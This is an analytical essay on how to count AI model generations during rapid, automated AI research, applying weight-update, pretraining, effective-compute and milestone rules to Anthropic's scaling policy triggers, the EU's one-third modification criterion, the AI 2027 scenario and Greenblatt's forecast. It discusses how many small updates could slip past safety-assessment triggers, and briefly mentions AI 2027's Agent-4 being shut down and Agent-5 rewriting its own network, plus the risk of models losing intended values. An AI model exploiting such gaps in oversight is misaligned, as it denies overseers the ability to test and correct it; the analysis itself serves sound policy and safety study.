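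DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero improved on its network's initial evaluation of a Go position by searching through possible continuations, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the results of the search. A new network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55 percent of the games between them, so each replacement was a clear, countable step. For AlphaZero, the program's successor, DeepMind dropped the contest and continually updated a single network. The cycle of search and training was the same, but it was no longer divided into separate generations.

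Language-model developers have a similar choice. A model goes through a small cycle of amplification and distillation when it attempts a task several times and is trained towards the better attempts. Near-continuous reinforcement learning keeps repeating this cycle. A company could run a thousand small cycles or combine the same work into ten large ones. Counting cycles therefore works only if the company finishes a distinct round of amplification before it trains the next model. The count also leaves out updates made for other purposes, such as a patch that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

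### Anthropic's trigger for a full assessment

Anthropic used to have an explicit rule for when many small changes to a model added up to require new safety tests. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, measured by automated tests in areas relevant to risk, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's capabilities. Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary if a model met neither condition, though the officer responsible for the policy could order an assessment at any time.

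The second condition included better prompts and scaffolds, so it covered some changes that the weight-update rule misses. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no good way to measure the effect of these improvements. The limit was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) explains that it extended the limit to six months in October 2024 to avoid rushed testing, after completing one round of evaluations three days late.

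Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully assessed, which prevented small steps from escaping the rule indefinitely. If every update raises effective compute by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the number of updates needed to reach a multiple $k$ is

$$n = \frac{\ln k}{\ln(1+\varepsilon)}$$

If each update brings a gain of 1 percent, the 140th update crosses the fourfold threshold. At one update every five hours, this would take 29 days. Someone who compared each model only with the one before it would see 140 changes of 1 percent and never order an assessment.

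The six-month condition was less suited to a takeoff. Anthropic defined effective compute by the performance of a pretrained model and planned to track it during pretraining, so gains from reinforcement learning fell mainly under the six-month condition. At the recent growth rate of 15-fold a year, effective compute also grows fourfold in about six months, so the two conditions roughly matched. If post-training became ten times as productive, six months would bring as much improvement as five years at the old pace. A company on Composer's schedule would deploy almost 900 checkpoints in those six months.

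Anthropic tried to allow for improvements between assessments by including in each assessment an informal forecast of how much further training and better prompting might raise the results before the next round. This partly answers the argument that a test describes only one checkpoint. With a large enough safety margin, a test of one model can justify some confidence in hundreds of similar successors. But the margin depends on the forecast, which is least reliable when progress is speeding up.

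Critics also asked how firmly Anthropic had committed itself by promising to check "routinely" whether a model had met either condition. A commenter quoted in the forum discussion *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* called this wording problematic and preferred a commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that they did not understand the objection.

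Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and moved to a regular schedule. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, long enough for 144 updates on Composer's schedule. Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

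Under a fixed schedule, hundreds of minor updates can't postpone the next report. The conditions for an extra analysis also use every previously analysed model as the baseline, so small gains should add up. But Anthropic now judges what counts as significant instead of using a set multiple like the old fourfold increase.

The new policy also refers to model generations without defining them. One of its thresholds for automated AI research compares current progress with the fastest "extended progress" before AI contributed much, and a footnote specifies "at least three model generations". Three tenfold jumps in effective compute would take about 30 months at the recent rate, while three Composer checkpoints would take 15 hours. Anthropic presumably means something closer to major releases, but the intervals between those also vary, and its three launches in April, June and November 2026 spanned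 only seven months.

### The European one-third criterion

The EU's AI Act makes the provider of a general-purpose model responsible for documenting it and, if the model is among the most advanced, for assessing and reducing serious risks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for the most advanced models and $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP for others.

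The guidelines are not binding, and the one-third threshold is only indicative. The main criterion is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risks. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describes a case-by-case assessment, with a general presumption of significant change above one third.

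For the original developer, however, the Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of the large pretraining run, and it counts everything the developer later does to the model as part of the same model. If Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 further with half the compute originally used to train it, the result would still be the same model, but if Cursor did the same training, the one-third criterion would make Cursor the provider of a modified model. The Commission makes this distinction because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large outside modification will change the risks. The developer of a model in the highest-risk class must assess the risks of its own updates continuously anyway, so its duties don't depend on whether those updates count as new models.

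The criterion can miss important modifications that use little compute. If an outside company had added reasoning training to GPT-4o, the added training would probably have used well below one third of the model's original training compute, despite the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI estimated on some tests. A regulator would have had to look at the model's abilities to see that it had changed significantly.

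Small modifications raise a further problem, because the criterion compares "the modification" with "the original model". If a company adds training worth 10 percent of the original compute every three months, each addition is well below one third, but the fourth brings the total to 40 percent. The company becomes a provider within the year only if the regulator adds them up. The problem is even harder when several companies modify a model in turn. If three companies each add 30 percent to the total training compute of the model they received, the final model has had more than twice the original compute, but no company has added as much as one third to the model it started with.

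## The models of AI 2027, counted by each definition

The four counting rules can produce very different counts for the same company. *AI 2027* is a convenient test case because it names and dates OpenBrain's models and describes how the company makes most of them. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 in the race ending, but in the slowdown ending it shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent line of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4.

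| Model | First use | Stated training compute (FLOP) | Progress multiplier | How OpenBrain makes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | 2025 | $10^{27}$ | – | Not described |
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | $4 \times 10^{27}$ | 1.5, later 2 | Large training run, then frequent updates |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | – | 3 | Almost continuous reinforcement learning, with new weights every day |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | – | 4, later 10 and 25 | Adds "neuralese", long-term memory and iterated distillation and amplification |
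| Agent-4 | September 2027 | $4 \times 10^{28}$, in a note | 50, later 70 | Starts as a copy of Agent-3, then gets much more post-training |
| Agent-5 (race) | November 2027 | – | – | Agent-4 rewrites much of its own network as readable code |
| Safer-1 (slowdown) | October 2027 | – | 20 | Uses Agent-2's pretraining, without neuralese |
| Safer-2 (slowdown) | January 2028 | – | – | Similar architecture to Safer-1, with a new training method |
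| Safer-3 (slowdown) | February 2028 | – | 200 | More advanced architecture, similar to Agent-4's |
| Safer-4 (slowdown) | April 2028 | – | – | Safer-3 designs it |

AI 2027 uses "neuralese" to mean reasoning that a model passes back to itself as long lists of numbers instead of written words. The table leaves out two cheaper versions, Agent-1-mini (late 2026) and Agent-3-mini (July 2027).

AI 2027 gives few compute figures after Agent-1, which uses four times as much compute as Agent-0. OpenBrain's new data centres could train a model with $10^{28}$ FLOP in 150 days, but the scenario does not say whether Agent-2 is trained with that much.

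### Names and milestones

In the race ending, OpenBrain introduces Agent-2, Agent-3, Agent-4 and Agent-5 during 2027, at intervals of about two, six and two months. Counting by name would add a fifth model, Agent-3-mini. The public would count only Agent-3-mini, because OpenBrain keeps the others for itself and a few officials that year.

The names also leave out some models. According to a note in the scenario, *AI 2027* expects OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months but skips the incremental ones for brevity. A single name can also cover a lot of change. In March, Agent-3 speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 4. By August, OpenBrain's multiplier is 25, and Agent-4 has not yet arrived.

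Counting by milestone gives a smoother acceleration. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March, a Superhuman AI Researcher in August, a Superintelligent AI Researcher in November and artificial superintelligence in December, so the intervals are five, three and one months. Agent-2 reaches none of these milestones, and Agent-5 reaches the last two.

The scenario gives conflicting dates for the second milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. The table of milestones puts it in August, but the September chapter introduces Agent-4 under the title "Agent-4, the Superhuman AI Researcher". A late version of Agent-3 may already qualify in August, when research is going 25 times as fast, the multiplier that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to this milestone. In that case, Agent-4 is a new generation by name but not by milestone. If the September title is right, the intervals between milestones become six,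 two and one months.

AI 2027 has a similar mismatch over coding. The July chapter mentions "OpenBrain's automated coder from January", which must be Agent-2, but the superhuman coder arrives only with Agent-3 in March. Agent-2 could be an automated coder without being a superhuman one, which also has to be very fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers.

The one-month gap before superintelligence is also much more precise than the forecast behind it. Assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave median dates of July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028 for the other three milestones. These dates differ from the story's because they kept adjusting the forecast after settling the story's dates. Their 80 percent interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

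In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain introduces four models between October 2027 and April 2028, compared with one in the race ending, even though superintelligence arrives four months later than in that ending. Safer-1 is deliberately less capable than Agent-4, with a multiplier of 20 when Agent-4 had reached 70. Safer-2 roughly matches Agent-4 as it was in October. Neither reaches a new milestone. Safer-3 comes close to the multiplier of 250 that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect from a Superintelligent AI Researcher, and Safer-4 is superintelligent, so the four models cover at most two new capability tiers.

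### Fresh pretraining runs

OpenBrain probably has one or two new generations in 2027 under the pretraining rule. Agent-2 is the clearest case, because a note on Safer-1 refers to "the Agent-2 pretraining". But OpenBrain is already post-training Agent-2 in January, so it pretrained the model earlier. Agent-2 counts as a 2027 generation only if a generation dates from the model's first use.

Agent-3 could be a new network or an altered Agent-2. Neuralese makes pretraining less efficient, because the model can no longer predict many words in parallel. AI 2027 expects neuralese to become worthwhile by April 2027, partly because post-training will make up a larger share of training. This suggests that OpenBrain adds neuralese to a network it already has. The note on Safer-1 supports this reading, since it describes OpenBrain as starting from Agent-2's pretraining and removing the neuralese. Agent-2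 came before neuralese, so the description makes most sense if Agent-3 is Agent-2's network with neuralese added.

The file sizes, however, suggest that Agent-3 had its own pretraining. The Agent-2 checkpoint that Chinese spies steal is about 3 terabytes, while Agent-3 is around 10, and a network three times as large would probably have to be pretrained separately. But both figures are rough, and the two files may store their weights at different precisions.

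Agent-4 should not count as a new generation, since it begins as a copy of Agent-3 and shares its pretraining setup. OpenBrain had also decided in June against new giant runs. Yet a note says that OpenBrain tested Agent-4's architecture at small scale and then scaled it up, and that it now takes about three weeks to train on a large part of OpenBrain's chips.

The note's arithmetic starts from the human brain, which performs roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second, or $10^{24}$ in thirty years. Agent-4's architecture needs about 4,000 times as much computation to learn the same skills, and OpenBrain wants it to have ten lifetimes' worth of knowledge:

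$$10^{24} \times 4{,}000 \times 10 = 4 \times 10^{28} \text{ FLOP}$$

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. In the note, OpenBrain has 100 million of these, enough to finish the run in 12 days, or in three weeks using just over half of them. But Kokotajlo and Lifland put the company's total at only about 10 million in 2027. With that many, the run would take almost four months even using every chip, so OpenBrain would have had to start it by May. This makes the main text's account of Agent-4 as a further-trained Agent-3 easier to believe.

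Kokotajlo and Lifland add that OpenBrain generally doesn't retrain from scratch after the superhuman coder, but sometimes does a lot of distillation before it continues training with a new paradigm. This might reconcile the two accounts, because OpenBrain could train a new network to imitate Agent-3 and then continue training that network. Strictly, the network would be a new generation because it would start from random weights, even though most of its abilities would come from Agent-3.

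Agent-5 fits the pretraining rule least well. In the race ending, AI Futures Project describes it as something between a neural network and an ordinary computer program, which Agent-4 makes by untangling its own circuits. Although this is the most radical design change in the story, Agent-5 doesn't count as a new generation under the rule because it involves no new network with random weights.

If Agent-2 counts towards 2027, the total is one, or two if Agent-3 is also a new network. A literal reading of the note on Agent-4 could make it three. Dating each generation by the start of its training run lowers these totals to zero, one and two.

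### Jumps in effective compute

For the effective-compute rule, the progress multipliers can be added up. A multiplier of 3 for two months brings six months of normal algorithmic progress. If each multiplier stays constant until the writers give the next one, the total from January to the end of September 2027 is

$$(2 \times 3) + (3 \times 4) + (2 \times 10) + (1 \times 25) + (1 \times 50) = 113 \text{ months}$$

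or about 9.4 years. September alone contributes 44 percent of this.

The multipliers would more plausibly rise gradually. If they grow exponentially between the stated values and reach 70 at the start of October, the total is 12.9 years. The early values have little effect, since the total would fall only from 113 months to 109 if AI had given no help in January and February. This matters because AI Futures Project has since become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding, which is a large part of why its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later.

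Turning years of progress into jumps requires assuming how much software normally improves in a year. The table uses the lower total of 9.4 years.

| Normal yearly gain from software | Hundredfold jumps | Tenfold jumps | Fourfold jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (0.3 OOMs) | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| 3.2x (0.5 OOMs) | 2.4 | 4.7 | 7.8 |
| 4.5x (0.65 OOMs) | 3.1 | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| 10x (1 OOM) | 4.7 | 9.4 | 15.6 |

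The third row uses Greenblatt's guess for useful tasks, and the first and last rows use the low end and best guess of Epoch AI's estimate, respectively. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite Tom Davidson's figure of roughly 3 to 4 OOMs for three normal years of AI progress. If half of that comes from software, the yearly software gain is between 0.5 and 0.67 OOMs, which supports the two middle rows. The same nine months could still contain from one to fifteen complete generations.

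At half an OOM a year, each tenfold jump takes 24 months of normal progress. In the story these jumps come at very uneven intervals:

| Tenfold jump | Date in 2027 | Time since the previous jump |
|---|---|---|
| First | Mid-June | 5.6 months (since 1 January) |
| Second | Mid-August | 8 weeks |
| Third | Early September | 3.5 weeks |
| Fourth | Around 20 September | 2 weeks |

A single jump covers Agent-2 and the first three months of Agent-3, while the third and fourth jumps both fall in Agent-4's first month. If Agent-4's architecture takes three weeks to train, one training run in September would last longer than the interval between two generations.

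These counts cover only software. If the computing power available for training keeps growing by half an order of magnitude a year, it will add another 0.4 orders of magnitude by the end of September.

A more serious problem is that a year of progress may not always bring the same gain. In an example about a multiplier of 100, AI 2027 guesses that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 might halve only 5 to 10 times before progress levels off. That would be 1.5 to 3 OOMs, less than the 4.7 in the second row of the table. This isn't necessarily a limit for Agent-4, because making an old model cheaper may run into limits sooner than making a better one. But AI 2027 also expects OpenBrain to reach the limits of the Agent-4 paradigm soon after September, and a count based on multipliers alone would miss that.

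### Updates to the weights

OpenBrain trains each day's version of Agent-2 on data that the previous day's version produced. By March, three huge data centres produce this data and another two update the weights. At one generation a day, Agent-2 goes through about 59 generations before Agent-3 replaces it. If OpenBrain kept this pace with its later models, there would be 365 generations in the year.

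These daily generations would also grow during the year. In January, one day brings three days of normal algorithmic progress, a gain of about 1 percent at half an OOM a year. In September, one day brings 50 days of progress, a gain of about 17 percent. Nine of the September updates would equal the fourfold increase that once triggered a full safety assessment at Anthropic.

AI 2027 sometimes distinguishes versions of the same model. For instance, it compares Safer-2 with "the October version of Agent-4". In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's researchers question frozen copies of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, to check whether their accounts of past research agree.

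The weight-update rule also fits Agent-5 poorly. Once part of a model is readable code, someone can change its behaviour by editing the code instead of training the weights. The rewriting of Agent-5 continues until mid-2028, and the rule would miss any improvement made only in code.

### If reality is slower than the story

In August 2026, the forecasters estimated that events had so far moved at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They judged the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The mid-2026 chapter was less accurate, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects as it does in the story. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public cares about AI.

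If the same pace continued through the events of 2027, the intervals would stretch as follows:

| Interval | In the story | At 90% of the pace | At 70% of the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 to Agent-3 | 2 months | 2.2 months | 2.9 months |
| Agent-3 to Agent-4 | 6 months | 6.7 months | 8.6 months |
| Agent-4 to Agent-5 | 2 months | 2.2 months | 2.9 months |
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 5 months | 5.6 months | 7.1 months |
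| Superhuman to Superintelligent AI Researcher | 3 months | 3.3 months | 4.3 months |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher to superintelligence | 1 month | 1.1 months | 1.4 months |
| Third to fourth tenfold software jump | 2 weeks | 16 days | 3 weeks |

These changes are small compared with the writers' uncertainty. When they published the scenario, they thought the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower.

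A slower pace changes the count for a fixed calendar year much more, because delays build up from the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 90 percent of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder moves from March to May 2027 and the Superhuman AI Researcher from August to November. The last two milestones move into 2028, so the count for 2027 falls from four to two. At 70 percent, even the superhuman coder doesn't arrive until around the end of 2027.

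Slower progress would not necessarily affect the other two rules in the same way. A company can update a model's weights every day even if each update brings little improvement. Cursor's five-hour update cycle for Composer is already almost five times as fast as the fictional Agent-2's daily cycle, though Composer is more specialised. The number of pretraining runs could even rise if slower progress gave OpenBrain less reason to prefer continuous reinforcement learning.

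The August estimate is also an average of measures that gave different results. AI's effect on the speed of research, which largely determines the intervals in 2027, was much further behind the story than the other measures. This was partly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began.

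## One year of automated research, counted four ways

Some of the counts for *AI 2027* differ because the scenario is vague about how OpenBrain trains its models. A single numerical forecast avoids that problem. In the Redwood Research essay on effective compute, Greenblatt's median forecast is that effective compute will grow by 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) in the first year after AI fully automates AI research, if the company goes as fast as it can. Greenblatt counts AI research as fully automated if the company could take all but five or ten people off it and, after a short adjustment, lose less than 5 percent of its speed.

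Six OOMs is a millionfold gain, which the essay attributes to better software. Greenblatt imagines the company starting the year with 20,000 copies of an AI that is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and works 50 times as fast as a human. The company ends the year with 20 million copies that work 200 times as fast as a human and are far more skilled than any human researcher. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, a 2026 interview, he gave a similar median of "four or five years of AI progress" in one year, and compared five years to the jump from GPT-3 to Claude Mythos 5. At the recent growth rate of 15-fold a year, four to five years is 4.7 to 5.9 OOMs.

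The table keeps the forecast at 6 OOMs, spread evenly over the year, and changes only the definition of a generation.

| What counts as a generation | Generations in the year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hundredfold jump in effective compute | 3 | 4 months |
| Tenfold jump | 6 | 2 months |
| Fourfold jump | 10 | 5 weeks |
| Doubling | 20 | 18 days |
| Pretraining run of 100 days | 3 | 100 days |
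| Pretraining run of 30 days | 12 | 30 days |
| Pretraining run, each half as long as the last, down to a week | 29 | 12.5 days |
| Level on AI Futures Project's ladder | 2 | 6 months |
| Daily update to the weights | 365 | 1 day |

The counts for fourfold jumps and doublings are rounded up very slightly, from 9.97 and 19.93.

Greenblatt is very unsure of the forecast. An earlier version gave a 25 percent chance of fewer than 2.5 orders of magnitude and a 25 percent chance of more than 12. If a generation is a tenfold jump, that range runs from two complete generations to twelve. Switching the definition from hundredfold jumps to doublings changes the count by more than that, even though the forecast stays the same.

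### How many training runs fit into the year

A company that trains models one at a time, with 100 days for each run, completes three runs in a year and is 65 days into the fourth when the year ends. With 30-day runs, it completes twelve.

The company could also shorten its runs as research speeds up. If each run takes half as long as the last, the first four take 100, 50, 25 and 12.5 days, or 187.5 days in total. Without a minimum length, an endless number of runs would fit into the first 200 days. In practice there must be a minimum, because a company can only split training across so many chips at once. If the minimum is a week, another 25 runs fit into the rest of the year, for a total of 29.

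Forethought assumes that each halving of training time uses up one doubling of software efficiency, so cutting a run from 100 days to a week uses up almost 1.2 OOMs of efficiency gains. At Greenblatt's rate of 1.2 standard deviations of skill per OOM, the model would be about 1.4 standard deviations less skilled than one trained for 100 days with the same software. It would probably also be smaller, so the company could run three or four times as many copies.

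The benefit of a shorter run is that it can use newer software. Suppose software improves by 6 OOMs over the year whatever the company does, and each run uses only the software available on its first day. We can then compare the last model from each schedule with a model trained for 100 days using the software from the start of the year.

| Schedule | Complete runs | Last run starts | Gain in effective compute |
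|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days each | 3 | Day 200 | 2,000x |
| 30 days each | 12 | Day 330 | 80,000x |
| Halving, down to a week | 29 | Day 355 | 49,000x |

The schedule with 29 generations ends the year with a less capable model than the schedule with 12. At this pace, Epoch AI's formula gives a best training run length of 26 days, so week-long runs are too short and 100-day runs are much too long. None of the schedules reaches the full millionfold gain, because even the last model lacks the newest software. A company could make up part of the difference with post-training.

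These figures also leave out what a company learns from finishing a model. Greenblatt said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that companies already accept worse final performance to train smaller models and get through more rounds. As evidence, he noted that the price of a million output tokens had risen only from about $30 for GPT-4 to about $50 for Mythos, which suggests that models have grown less than one might expect. He thought there were other reasons for the slow growth, including disappointing results from some very large runs and the fact that reinforcement learning benefits more from small models.

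### Why the number of milestones doesn't follow from the OOMs

To count capability tiers, a forecaster has to know how much skill each OOM brings and which levels are on the list.

The Superintelligent AI Researcher must exceed the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that researcher and the company's median one. In a field of 2 million people, Redwood Research's essay places the best few researchers at an AI company about 4.5 standard deviations above the field's median and the company's median employee about 1.5 above it, so the AI must be 6 standard deviations better than the best researchers. If it starts the year level with them and gains 1.2 standard deviations per OOM, it reaches that threshold after 5 OOMs, or ten months. If it gains only 0.9 per OOM, which is well within Greenblatt's error bars, it doesn't reach the threshold that year, and there is no new generation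 of this kind.

Greenblatt also tries a method that avoids OOMs. It measures progress in gaps, where one gap is the distance from the company's median employee to its best researchers, and the milestone is two gaps beyond the best. Suppose AI took two years of normal progress to cross the first gap. The forecast five years of progress in one year would then cover 2.5 more gaps, enough to pass the milestone. But if AI crossed the first gap in one year while already progressing three times as fast as normal, that gap was worth three years of normal progress. The same five years would then cover only 1.7 more gaps, and AI would not reach the milestone.

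It is harder to tell whether the AI reaches the other levels within the year. An AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) seems likely. Greenblatt assumes that the AI starts only about one standard deviation below the best humans in research fields other than its own, and expects it to beat humans at every job, probably within a year of full automation. Artificial Superintelligence is less likely. In a profession of 2 million people, the best person is about 5 standard deviations above the median, so a superintelligence would have to be about 15 standard deviations above it, and Greenblatt's AI ends the year at about 11.

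That gives two new generations on the AI Futures Project's ladder. The earlier list by Kokotajlo and Lifland doesn't include TED-AI, so the same year contains only one new generation on that list. If they had put a level at every standard deviation of research skill, Greenblatt's year would contain seven.

### When the pace changes during the year

A steady rate is unlikely when AI does the research, because each improvement affects how quickly the next one arrives. Suppose the first doubling of some quantity takes a time $d$ and every later doubling takes $b$ times as long as the one before. The total time for an endless series is

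$$T = d + db + db^2 + db^3 + \dots$$

Everything after the first term is $b$ times the whole series, so $T = d + bT$, which gives

$$T = \frac{d}{1-b}$$

This holds only if $b$ is below 1. Otherwise, the doublings never get shorter and the total grows without limit.

If $d$ is three months and $b$ is 0.7, the first four doublings take 3, 2.1, 1.5 and 1 months, and infinitely many doublings would take ten months in total. If $b$ is 1.2, the first four take 3, 3.6, 4.3 and 5.2 months. Only three doublings finish in the first year, and ten take six and a half years.

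Both values of $b$ come from the AI Futures Project. In the model behind *AI 2027*, $b$ was about 0.7 (between 0.64 and 0.78, depending on the part of the model). In the December 2025 model, the median is 1.2 if AI's research taste is the only thing that improves. The forecasters are very uncertain about this number. In 38 percent of their simulations $b$ is below 1, so each doubling is faster than the last, and in 17 percent it is below 0.7. Takeoff in the full model is also faster than $b$ alone implies, because the company keeps getting more chips and better automated coders.

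In both models, the quantity that doubles is AI R&D uplift, which is easy to mistake for effective compute. The newer model's calculation for research taste shows how the two are related:

$$b = 2^{\beta/m - 1}$$

Here $m$ is the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The median values are $m = 0.248$ and $\beta = 0.315$, which make $b$ about 1.2. If ideas never became harder to find, $\beta$ would be zero and $b$ would be 0.5, the lowest value the model allows.

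One doubling of uplift therefore takes about four doublings of effective compute, so Greenblatt's 6 OOMs, or about 20 doublings of effective compute, contain about five doublings of uplift. If each doubling of uplift takes 20 percent longer than the one before, each doubling of effective compute takes only about 5 percent longer, and the last of the 20 takes about 2.4 times as long as the first. Mistakenly applying the 20 percent to each doubling of effective compute would make the last take 32 times as long.

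The next table shows how many days each tenfold jump takes for both values of $b$, using this conversion and keeping the year's total at 6 OOMs.

| Tenfold jump | $b = 0.7$ | Steady rate | $b = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 112 | 61 | 40 |
| Second | 84 | 61 | 47 |
| Third | 62 | 61 | 55 |
| Fourth | 46 | 61 | 63 |
| Fifth | 35 | 61 | 74 |
| Sixth | 26 | 61 | 86 |

Each column has six generations, two months apart on average. But a company that needs a month to test each new model could keep up all year in the last column, while in the first column it would fall behind at the sixth jump.

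The count changes if the forecaster fixes the starting speed instead of the year's total. If the first tenfold jump takes two months, the company completes four jumps in the year when $b = 1.2$, while the endless series of jumps would finish in eight months when $b = 0.7$.

A change in $d$ can have almost as large an effect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what happens when AI surpasses the human experts who now supply high-quality training data. The AI then has to produce better data than any that exists, which is harder than collecting it from people. The article argues that this makes every later step harder by roughly the same proportion, so each step might take 50 percent longer, but progress would still accelerate.

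In the example with three-month doublings, the data problem would raise $d$ to four and a half months and leave $b$ at 0.7. The infinite series of doublings would take 15 months instead of ten, and only four doublings would finish within the year. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that the data problem slows every doubling by the same proportion. If good data became steadily harder to make as AI improved, $b$ would rise too.

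A shortage of compute is more likely to affect $b$. Some new algorithms help only in larger training runs, and Forethought accepts that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if the compute for training stopped growing. That would halve $r$, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. An $r$ of 1.8, for example, would fall to 0.9. Progress accelerates only if $r$ is above 1, so each doubling of software would then take longer than the last.

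### How many jumps are left before software reaches its limits

Any real series of improvements eventually ends. Forethought's paper on the size of a software intelligence explosion estimates that software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI automates research. This leaves room for 3 to 8 hundredfold jumps, 6 to 16 tenfold jumps, about 10 to 27 fourfold jumps, or 20 to 53 doublings, regardless of how fast they come.

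If the first AI to automate research takes $10^{28}$ operations to train, it learns 4 OOMs less efficiently than a human brain, which uses roughly $10^{24}$ over a lifetime. Forethought widens this to between 2 and 6 OOMs because both figures are uncertain.

It then estimates how far human learning is from the best possible. The brain has about $10^{14}$ connections but takes in only about a billion data points in thirty years, at one per second. By the standards of language models, that is far too little data for a network of its size, and fixing this might make learning 10 to 100,000 times as efficient. Better teaching material might add a factor of 3 to 300, and freedom from the brain's physical constraints a factor of 3 to 100. Several smaller gains bring the total to 4 to 14 OOMs. Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because some gains may overlap.

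Many of these factors are guesses, and Forethought calls the distance to the limits a "massive remaining uncertainty". The gains would also be far larger than any on record. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 rose by 2 OOMs in three years, and Forethought does not know of a much larger gain over any period.

A company would probably slow down well before it reached the limit. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software takes

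$$2^{\,p(1/r-1)}$$

times as long as the last, where $p$ is about 0.3 and reflects the diminishing returns to having more researchers work in parallel. The median for $r$ is 1.2 at the start, and it falls in a straight line to zero at the limit. Progress therefore accelerates for only the first sixth of the way, or about 1.8 OOMs if the limit is 11 OOMs away. Three quarters of the way there, each doubling takes 1.6 times as long as the one before.

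This makes Greenblatt's 6 OOMs in one year hard to believe if the limit is only 6 OOMs away, but Greenblatt's rough guess was that about 12 OOMs would remain. Forethought's simulations, which hold the supply of chips fixed, give about a 60 percent chance of at least three tenfold jumps within a year and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten such jumps. These chances barely change when the company has to retrain its models.

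The limit applies only to software improvements, so more chips would allow further jumps in effective compute. A company at the limit could also keep starting new pretraining runs and updating its weights every day. Under the two rules that count those events, it would add generations without making its models any better.

### Which assumption changes each count most

Each row below changes one assumption about the year and leaves the others alone.

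| Counting rule | Change | Count before | Count after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining runs of equal length | From 100 days to 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Pretraining runs that halve in length | Minimum from a week to a day | 29 | 173 |
| Pretraining runs that halve in length | First run from 100 days to 30 | 29 | 47 |
| Pretraining runs that get shorter | Each 70% as long as the last, instead of 50% | 29 | 15 |
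| Jumps in effective compute at a steady rate | From tenfold to fourfold | 6 | 10 |
| Tenfold jumps, with the first taking two months | $b$ from 1.2 to 0.7 | 4 | 6 to 16 |
| Updates to the weights | From daily to every five hours | 365 | 1,750 |

When pretraining runs get shorter over the year, the count depends most on their minimum length. The company reaches that minimum about halfway through the year and repeats runs of that length for the rest of it. If the minimum were 30 days instead of a week, the count would fall from 29 to 9. To predict the count, a forecaster needs to know how much engineers can shorten a training run, which can't be inferred from Greenblatt's forecast of 6 OOMs.

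When generations are counted as jumps in effective compute, $b$ matters more than the size of the jump once $b$ falls below 1, because only the limits of software then keep the count finite. If $b$ stayed at 0.7 up to a limit 16 orders of magnitude away, the company would complete its sixth tenfold jump on day 198 and its sixteenth on day 237. The last ten generations would take 39 days, less than half as long as one 100-day training run.

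## Arguments that depend on the number of generations

### Accumulated risk

Suppose that each time a company replaces one AI model with the next, there is a 1 percent chance that the new model loses the values the company intended. If $p$ is that chance and $N$ is the number of generations, the intended values survive with probability

$$P = (1-p)^N$$

$P$ is 97 percent if Greenblatt's year of automated research contains three generations and under 3 percent if it contains 365. With a new generation every five hours, $P$ would fall to about 1 percent by the end of March.

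The company trains exactly the same models in each case. The mistake is to keep the 1 percent while shrinking the generation it applies to. A daily update brings less than a hundredth of the progress of a hundredfold jump, measured in OOMs, so there is no reason to give both the same risk. Someone who thinks the whole year carries a 3 percent risk has to lower the risk per daily update to

$$1 - 0.97^{1/365} \approx 0.00008$$

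or about 0.008 percent.

If the risk depends only on the amount of progress, the definition of a generation doesn't change the total. A risk of 1 percent per tenfold jump is the same as 0.6 percent per fourfold jump or 2 percent per hundredfold jump. In each case, the values have a 94 percent chance of surviving all 6 OOMs of Greenblatt's year.

A defender of the original argument could reply that the risk comes from particular events rather than from the amount of progress. A new architecture might make the company's monitoring tools useless, while a hundred routine updates might do no harm. Suppose a year contains three new architectures, each with a 1 percent risk, and 365 updates, each with a 0.001 percent risk. The values then have a 96.7 percent chance of surviving the year, and the architectures account for most of the risk.

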